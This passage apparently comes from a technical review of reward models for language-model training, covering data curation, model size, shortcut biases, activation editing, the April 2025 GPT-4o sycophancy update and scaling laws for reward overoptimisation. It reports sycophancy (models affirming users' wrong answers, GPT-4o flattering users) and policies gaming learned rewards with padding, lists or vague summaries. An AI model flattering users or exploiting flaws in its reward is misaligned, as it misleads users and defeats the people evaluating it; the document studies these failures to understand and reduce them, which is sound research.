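The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 49.3% to 86.5% on the hard pairs when Skywork replaced its 80,000 training pairs with 26 million curated ones. The smallest model trained on curated pairs, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well on the hard pairs as the 70-billion-parameter model trained without curation. Either the number of training pairs or their quality could be responsible.

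To curate the data, annotators first checked a starting set of pairs under strict rules, using a search engine for factual claims and having a language model run any code. Several strong language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, looked for its mistakes on the human-labelled ones, and added new pairs that resembled those mistakes. A second stage sorted tens of millions of existing pairs without human work, by checking each label against reward models from the first stage and, where needed, against language models. The researchers kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

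Liu and colleagues then removed parts of this process, using an earlier version of the data. Over the eight rounds, adding uncurated pairs raised the average score across their benchmarks from 70.0 to 72.2. Adding curated pairs raised it from 71.0 to 79.0, and it reached 83.0 when they also kept the pairs that failed the checks but reversed their labels. When models curated the pairs without human guidance, the score stalled at about 74. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not beat the starting model, and a reward model trained on all the popular open datasets together scored slightly below one trained on the best single mixture.

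How carefully annotators worked also mattered. The starting score was 71.0. It rose to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 with labels from people who also had a description of what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 with labels made under the full rules, with search and other tools. This supports the idea that collecting more hurried labels doesn't average out their errors, though these average scores don't measure reliance on a shortcut.

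Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about filtering. They used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to discard forum pairs that it disagreed with. This raised RM-Bench scores from 60.9% to 74.4% for models trained on Quora's data, but only from 72.5% to 73.5% for Stack Exchange's. A model trained on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs chose the wrong answer about three times out of four. They conclude that such a filter passes on the filtering model's standards, and they prefer to treat contradictory votes as real disagreement among people.

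Liu and colleagues offer a partial answer by comparing their filter with human judgement. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and with 92% of those it reversed. But the annotators followed guidelines that a language model had drafted, so some of this agreement may come from shared instructions. The labels also came partly from language models much larger than 8 billion parameters, so some of the benefit credited to curation comes from the size of the labelling models.

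Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another reveals little about the effect of size, because the choice of family also affects performance. On the same curated pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 16 points on the hard pairs, as much as Qwen3 gained from a 13-fold increase in size. Yet Llama with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion were level. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports gains of up to about 14% from switching families among models of similar size. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), larger reward models did better overall, but ones built on a 7-billion Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion Llama-based ones on mathematics. Qwen's language models are strong at mathematics, and the reward models seem to have inherited that strength.

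Length may also continue to matter in reward models that do better on hard pairs. Audits of finished reward models, such as *One Bias After Another* (2026), still find scores that rise with length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong, was an early reason to doubt that scale would help. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Perez and colleagues tested language models with automatically written questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred.

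Later studies do not show sycophancy rising steadily with model size. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested small open models that scored pictures of fantasy characters, sycophancy fell as size grew, with a correlation of −0.96. However, the reported p-value is consistent with a sample of only six models, and a related measure, how badly the scores matched the evidence, was more weakly linked to size, possibly by chance. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reacted least to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. None of these studies trained matched models that differ only in size, and all tested language models rather than reward models built from them.

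The amount of preference data has a more consistent but unwelcome effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a language model directly on random subsets of a preference dataset. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, roughly in step with how well the model learned the preferences overall. It took at least 75,000 pairs to match the sycophancy of the model trained on the full dataset, and the researchers could discard over 70% of that dataset without reducing sycophancy. Because the signal is spread thinly across so many pairs, it is hard to remove by filtering individual pairs.

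*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the labels. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model learns to score agreement highly. This is the case in which annotators reward the shortcut itself. Forum votes might teach less sycophancy, because most come from readers who did not ask the question and have less reason to enjoy being agreed with. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues' twelve tests did not include sycophancy.

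## Shortcuts that remain in strong reward models

In 2024, almost no reward model could pick the better of two answers more often than chance when the worse one had the more impressive style. The best models now get most of these pairs right, but they still sometimes score a correct answer below a wrong one because the correct answer is wordy, expresses doubt or contradicts the user.

### What the benchmark scores show

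RM-Bench, the source of the hard pairs, starts from prompts with one good and one bad answer, both detailed and formatted with markdown. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short. The three versions of each answer give nine ways to pair a good one with a bad one. Three of these are normal pairs, three are hard pairs, and three are easy pairs, where the good answer has the richer style. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat guessing when the bad answer had the richer style.

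Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scores 86.5% on the hard pairs, still compares well with newer systems. In *Skill-RM* (2026), it averages 92.8% over the three levels, against 91.5% for the paper's own method, in which a 27-billion-parameter language model judges answers by explicit criteria. Many other open reward models do much worse. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured five with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and their accuracy on the hard pairs ranged from 45% to 60%.

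*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's older set of 80,000 pairs. The model scored 42.4% on the hard pairs, about the same as the 42.1% of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Different teams trained the two models, but tripling the size without changing the labels seems not to have improved the score.

Their experiment also shows why the hard score alone can be misleading. They reweighted the training pairs to make the model better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones, then retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, and the average barely changed. The retrained model relied less on impressive style, but it was no better at recognising good content when the styles matched.

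*RewardBench 2* covers a wider range of skills. In most of its 1,865 test items, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Size does seem to help here. Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained Qwen3 models on their curated pairs, and the score rises from 61.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 78.2% at 8 billion. But the 8-billion Llama model reaches 84.1%, while a 70-billion Llama trained on the older data gets 76.5%. With *Skill-RM*'s method, the 27-billion model scores 85.0% and the 122-billion one 82.9%.

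Scores on RewardBench 2 may also partly reflect shortcuts in the benchmark itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a program to search for surface patterns that correlate with the correct label, and found some in this benchmark. They did not test whether reward models rely on these patterns.

### Five reward models on controlled tests

A benchmark gives one score for many skills, which makes it hard to see which features a model uses. *One Bias After Another*, by Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University, tests five reward models for several shortcuts separately. Three of the models came from Skywork's curated series: the strong Llama model and two built on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The fourth was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the fifth was a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language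 model.

For length, they used school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, both under 200 words on average. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier, at an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores by correctness should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often in both versions. None of the five did:

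| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. Overall, it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to these problems, but it does well when the correct one is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curation that overcorrected for the preference for length.

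The calculation with two features shows how this could happen. Length had a weight of 0.85 there because people chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. If the longer answer wins only 40% of the time after curation, the weight becomes ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the model consistently penalises length instead of rewarding it. The weight is right only if this share matches the real value of length, which differs between a proof and a yes-or-no question. This explanation is untested, because the researchers had no uncurated versions of the same models to compare.

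RM-Bench seems to contradict the result for length. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 70% on the hard pairs, and its average implies about 92% on the easy ones, so it still favours the richer style there. This is probably because RM-Bench's longer answers contain more detail and formatting, while the wordy mathematics solutions mostly contain padding. A reward model can value detail and penalise padding at the same time, so a single number for "length bias" can't show both effects, and a correlation between score and length proves little. For example, the same model's scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.30), although it penalises length when the answer stays the same.

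To test how reward models handle expressed uncertainty, the researchers put a short admission of doubt before answers to factual, reasoning and mathematics questions. A correct answer with doubt should still score higher than a wrong one, and a wrong answer should score higher with doubt than without it. The reward models mostly failed both tests. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average when the doubt was added to the correct answer. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork's Llama model scored the doubtful version of a wrong answer above the confident version only 0.7% of the time. Training a policy on such scores would strongly encourage it to sound confident.

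The position of the correct answer was a smaller problem for most models. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D and measured how accuracy varied. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation across positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the other four models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the three Skywork models varied by 2 points or less. When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa favoured the correct answer when it came last, and the others mostly favoured it when it came first.

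In the sycophancy test, the user's message proposed an answer. The test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so following a wrong one could not count as sensible deference to a better-informed user. All five models still gave the user's wrong answer the highest score at substantial rates, with 63% for DeBERTa, 58% for the Ai2 model, 31% for Skywork's Llama model, 43% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 24% for the larger one.

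The last test checked whether the reward models preferred the writing style of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how probable each answer was under each of ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine from each value, so a high result meant that the answer was unusually probable under that model compared with the others. The correlations between the reward models' scores and this measure were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, though some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

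Skywork's Qwen3 models showed little preference for the style of the models they were built on, with correlations near zero, although Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the pretrained model. The preference for Qwen2.5-7B's style could instead come from shared preference data. It may also not be a shortcut, because answers in that style may be better. This test, the only one of the five without controlled pairs, cannot separate style from quality.

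### The same training at two sizes

Comparing the two Qwen3 models comes closest to testing the effect of size, since Skywork trained both with the same pipeline and only the size of the base model differs much. The position figures below are averages over the four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Measure (lower is better) | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is wordy | 12 points | 14 points |
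| Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | 31 points | 23 points |
| Variation in accuracy across positions A to D | 10 points | 5 points |
| Agreement with the user's wrong answer | 43% | 24% |
| Average correlation with model style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Sycophancy and position bias nearly halved, the penalty for doubt fell by a quarter, and the other two hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the three explanations for why a shortcut predicts the labels. Better pretraining should reduce sycophancy because a model with firmer knowledge of the answer can rely less on the user's opinion. The length penalty probably comes from the curated labels themselves, which a larger model learns at least as well as a small one.

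The fall in sycophancy may overstate the effect of size. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question the model had already answered correctly, the small model still failed to score that answer highest 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the larger model. Some of the small model's apparent agreement with wrong suggestions is therefore probably instability, where any change to the prompt can reorder the scores. Keeping only questions that a model first answered correctly also lets through some that a weak model got right by luck. Both problems shrink as models improve, which is a benefit of size, but a different one from learning to ignore the user's opinion.

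Even the larger model sides with a wrong user about one time in four on questions it can answer. The equally large Ai2 model does so more than half the time.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts without retraining. They work on h, the hidden state that the scoring layer reads. For length, they average the hidden states of wordy correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and rescale the difference to length one. The result p is a direction in the model's internal activity that roughly stands for wordiness. They then remove from each new hidden state the part that lies along p:

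h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1 the removal is complete. For a linear scoring layer with weights u, the new score is

r′ = r − α(u · p)(p · h)

The term p · h measures how strongly an answer shows the direction, and u · p measures how much the scoring layer rewards or penalises it. If u · p is −0.4, the model penalises wordiness. Suppose a wordy correct solution scores 3 and has p · h = 10, while a short wrong one scores 4 and has p · h = 4. After the correction they score 7.0 and 5.6, so the correct solution ranks higher. The same formula works when the model rewards wordiness, because u · p is then positive.

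It worked well on the mathematics problems. The Ai2 model's accuracy with wordy correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%, and the larger Qwen3 model's from 71% to 81%, with almost no change on the concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy with wordy solutions fell from 84% to 47%, about chance, which confirms that it had been relying entirely on length. Skywork's Llama model improved by only two points. Using a similar direction for expressed doubt reduced the average penalty for a doubtful correct answer to nearly zero. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by about a point at most.

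Removing the length direction helped less with picking good answers. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy for the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. Over-correction matters when a wordy right answer is compared with a short wrong one, but such pairs seem to be rare among ordinary samples from a single model.

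The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers built a direction from answers that agree with the user's suggestion and answers that don't, then removed it. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, this cut the rate at which the larger Qwen3 model adopted wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had been getting wrong, it also cut the rate at which it adopted correct suggestions from 57% to 17%. On the mathematics questions, the Ai2 model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

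Length can be removed because it has nothing to do with whether a solution is right. Agreement is harder to remove because a user's opinion is often good evidence, so the model needs to separate agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. To test whether it can, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states. They measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The classifier separated wordy from concise solutions with an AUC of 0.99 or higher in the four newer models, which fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 after they removed a single direction. Its AUC for separating agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones was between 0.49 and 0.77 even before any direction was removed.

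Removing directions will not help if the model's hidden state barely distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, because the model lacks knowledge of which claim is true. The larger Qwen3 model has the highest of those values, 0.77, and the smaller one reaches only 0.57, which is modest evidence that size makes the needed feature more available. However, the two Llama models of similar size reach only about 0.61, so size alone does not supply it.

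### Where reward models and people disagree

Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with a known answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with human judgement on ordinary questions, using counterfactual pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In the jargon pair, for example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because a language model also makes unintended changes when it rewrites an answer, the researchers had it add the feature in one rewrite and remove it again in another, then compared the two rewrites.

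For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority vote served as the human preference. The researchers compared these preferences with the scores of four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's older data. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, usually because they scored the more technical or less specific answer higher when people did not.

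Lists were the exception. The models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists nearly as much, and the two disagreed in only about 13% of pairs, so the models had correctly learned a human preference. On sycophancy, reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better in 41% of pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people, which is a concern for any reward model trained on labels from language models.

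The researchers also looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the presence of a bias feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models'. The models had turned small imbalances in the data into strong preferences, which on average ran opposite to people's. Jargon probably accompanied real expertise in the training answers, and the models could detect the vocabulary more easily than the expertise.

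The main results average the four reward models, so they do not show whether the 27-billion-parameter model diverged less than the 2-billion-parameter one. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, most of them in a few minutes, and they might have judged differently on reflection. The sample of 100 pairs per feature is also small.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to include the unwanted feature. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features the models had not favoured more than people did. As with length, penalising a feature the model already weighs about right makes the model worse, and fixing one bias can create or strengthen another.

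### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed system concerns GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

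OpenAI explained the cause in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

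That assessment is tentative. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It has not published the weights of the signals or an experiment that removes only the thumbs data. It also does not say whether the thumbs data trained a reward model or was used in some other way, so the case is not direct evidence about which features a particular reward model used.

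The OpenAI case shows what happens when the people who provide the labels reward the shortcut themselves. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a shortage of feedback was hardly the problem. The model did well on the company's prepared tests and in small trials with users, but the trials went well partly because they also relied on what users liked. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were positive.

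## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward

Audits of strong reward models use answers that researchers wrote or sampled for the audit. When a developer optimises a policy against a reward model, the policy generates the answers, and training shifts it towards answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with a 12-million-parameter reward model and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers, the top-scoring one was "A sponge". With 100, it was a description of a tornado. The small model scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while a much larger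 reward model, used in place of human judgement, scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. With 30,000 answers, the small model's top-scoring answer was a pothole, which the larger model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so this riddle alone doesn't establish a trend.

Random error in the scores explains part of this. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 for the gold reward and 0.25 for the noise. An answer that scores 3 above average then has an expected gold reward of 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 above average. Choosing more strictly still raises the gold reward, though more slowly than the proxy score, so noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall.

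Quality falls only if its relation to the score changes as the answers become unusual. If longer answers were better throughout the preference data, the reward model has no evidence about where extra length stops helping and may keep rewarding it. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A correct answer can't become more correct but can still become longer, so under continued optimisation a shortcut such as length may be the only thing left to improve.

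### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. The model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and its scores served as the gold reward. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

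They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. If a policy drops nine tenths of its old answers and spreads its probability over the remaining tenth in the old proportions, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The laws use its square root, d = √KL. They give the gold reward relative to the starting policy:

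best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero where ln d = α/β − 1. Putting these distances back into the laws gives the height of each peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
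|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Some invented values, with α = 1 throughout, show how sensitive the peak is to β:

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 (n ≈ 150) | 1.00 |
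| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In both cases β falls by a fifth. The highest gold reward the policy can reach rises by 25% for best-of-n and 32% for reinforcement learning, and the policy can move much farther before that reward starts to fall.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond a good fit to the original data. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite there.

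Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the whole benefit of size came through β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to out-of-distribution failures and interpret its decline as growing robustness. This is about the most direct support possible for the claim that scale removes the mismatch, because it concerns the stage at which small reward models fail worst.

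If the line continued, β would reach zero at some size and the gold reward would never fall. The experiment doesn't support extrapolating that far. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, came from the same GPT-3 family and was trained on error-free labels, so it only had to imitate a similar model. The researchers say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually intend. They tested the case, discussed above for length, in which a weak model relies on a shortcut because it represents quality poorly, but not the case in which annotators reward the shortcut.

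The amount of preference data also mattered, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing. With more pairs they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many different pairs helped substantially, but making four passes over the same pairs did not. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data.

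The laws also allow an estimate of what fresh labels would add. Suppose a developer stops k times along the way, collects labels on the current policy's answers and trains a new reward model each time. If every round covers a distance of d/k, the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds raise the predicted gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short. But it suggests that where the preference pairs come from can matter as much as how many there are, because labelling the policy's latest answers brings them back into the reward model's training distribution.

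### A revision that counts preference pairs

Gao and his co-authors found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues provided one in September 2026: √min(log M, K), for M preference pairs and an allowed KL divergence of K. The theory behind it treats optimisation as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 draws lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above and the best of a million 4.9. This distance grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

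Preference data limits the draws, because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers and the labels carry no information about any others. Whatever reward model a developer fits to them, the expected gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer who allows too little divergence wastes some of the data, and one who allows too much risks overoptimisation. Since the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many pairs would justify choosing among up to ten times as many answers. The gain that the paper can guarantee depends on √M, however, so the safe increase may be nearer threefold.

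The tests used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact formula. The researchers made the noisy labels by drawing each choice at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which flipped about a third of them, and √log M still fitted well. This supports the premise that errors average out, but only for errors that don't consistently favour one direction.

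Under both laws, the gold reward at first rises in proportion to √KL. The revised law adds a ceiling that depends on the data, but it has no term for the size of the reward model. The researchers fitted separate constants for each of the three sizes, and their theory does not predict how these constants change with size. They selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy instead of training a new one, so no reward model was tested on the kind of answer that only long reinforcement learning produces.

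### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models, called judges, are language models that read a prompt and two stories and write which is better instead of giving a score. The policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and direct preference optimisation makes the chosen story more probable. The updated policy then writes the next pair, so the judge must constantly compare new kinds of story.

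The judges were built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and came in two versions. One gives only its verdict and learned by imitating correct verdicts. The other writes out its reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. With 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 83.2% of the time, up from 60.0% before training.

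As trainers they usually did worse. The researchers rated policies with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table gives the lead of the policy with the answer-only judge over the policy with the reasoning judge, each at its peak and both rated by the gold judge:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
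| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge led in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. Its average lead of 126 points means the gold judge would choose the story from the answer-only judge's policy about two times in three. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, since each setting has only one run per judge.

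In one run, a policy overoptimised against a reasoning judge; both models had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the policy's gold rating, which is on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501. By the end, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge had a slightly higher gold rating, 542.

The answer-only and reasoning judges differ in training method as well as format, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning causes the problem. But higher accuracy didn't guarantee a better policy even within a single training run. An earlier version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final version, with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss hold up equally well under optimisation. They trained all their reward models with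 one recipe, and the rule may hold only in that case.

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, and every mistake counts equally. A policy in training generates its own pairs, so a judge's mistake does far more damage if the policy can reach it repeatedly than if the policy never encounters it. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

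Increasing the judge's size helped much more consistently. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion produced peak gold ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. Across the whole grid, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points. Reasoning judges also benefited from size, but the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly beat the 14-billion one.

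All of these ratings depend on a gold judge that is itself a learned model, with 32 billion parameters. It learned from votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and agrees with held-out votes 79% of the time. Nobody checked how often people agree with it on stories written by optimised policies. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that did so well. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42, close to an even split.

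The gold judge appears to have shortcuts of its own. In one setting, when the policy trained with an answer-only judge reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. A reader of two such stories would notice the repetition, but the gold judge can't detect it because it compares one pair at a time for each prompt.

### Errors that reward models share

Another response to overrated answers is to average several reward models, in the hope that each overrates different answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then trained five reward models from each copy. The copies at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample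 of text they saw.

The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation selects. Two reward models from different pretrained copies chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, on both the summarising and dialogue tasks and at every size. Models from the same pretrained copy agreed more, and so overestimated the quality of the answers the others chose. The preference data evidently leaves much of the learned reward undetermined, and some of it depends on the pretraining seed.

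Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, especially when the models came from different pretrained copies. The researchers used the average score of five reward models to choose the best of many summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's 90% of the time when the five came from different pretrained copies, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead.

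The ensemble did not help with errors that all five of its members shared. After reinforcement learning on the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data and were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details that could be wrong.

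An ensemble signals a problem only when its members disagree. They often disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate the same way. The five copies were trained on different samples of the same kind of text and then on identical preference pairs, so it seems unlikely that different seeds would give them different shortcuts. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later variants reduce the computation ensembles need, for example by sharing one network among several scoring layers or by averaging the parameters of several reward models. However, sharing a network makes the members more alike.

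Larger proxy reward models gave some protection against overoptimisation in these experiments. Under reinforcement learning, the rating from the larger gold reward model sometimes fell while training still appeared to be going well. With ensembles of separately pretrained models, this happened only when the members were the smallest size. But the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and using PaLM 2, a separate language model, to compare the answers revealed more overoptimisation. A gold model can miss errors it shares with a proxy trained on the same data, so the curves from 2022 and 2026 may also understate overoptimisation.

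### Training a new policy on an old reward

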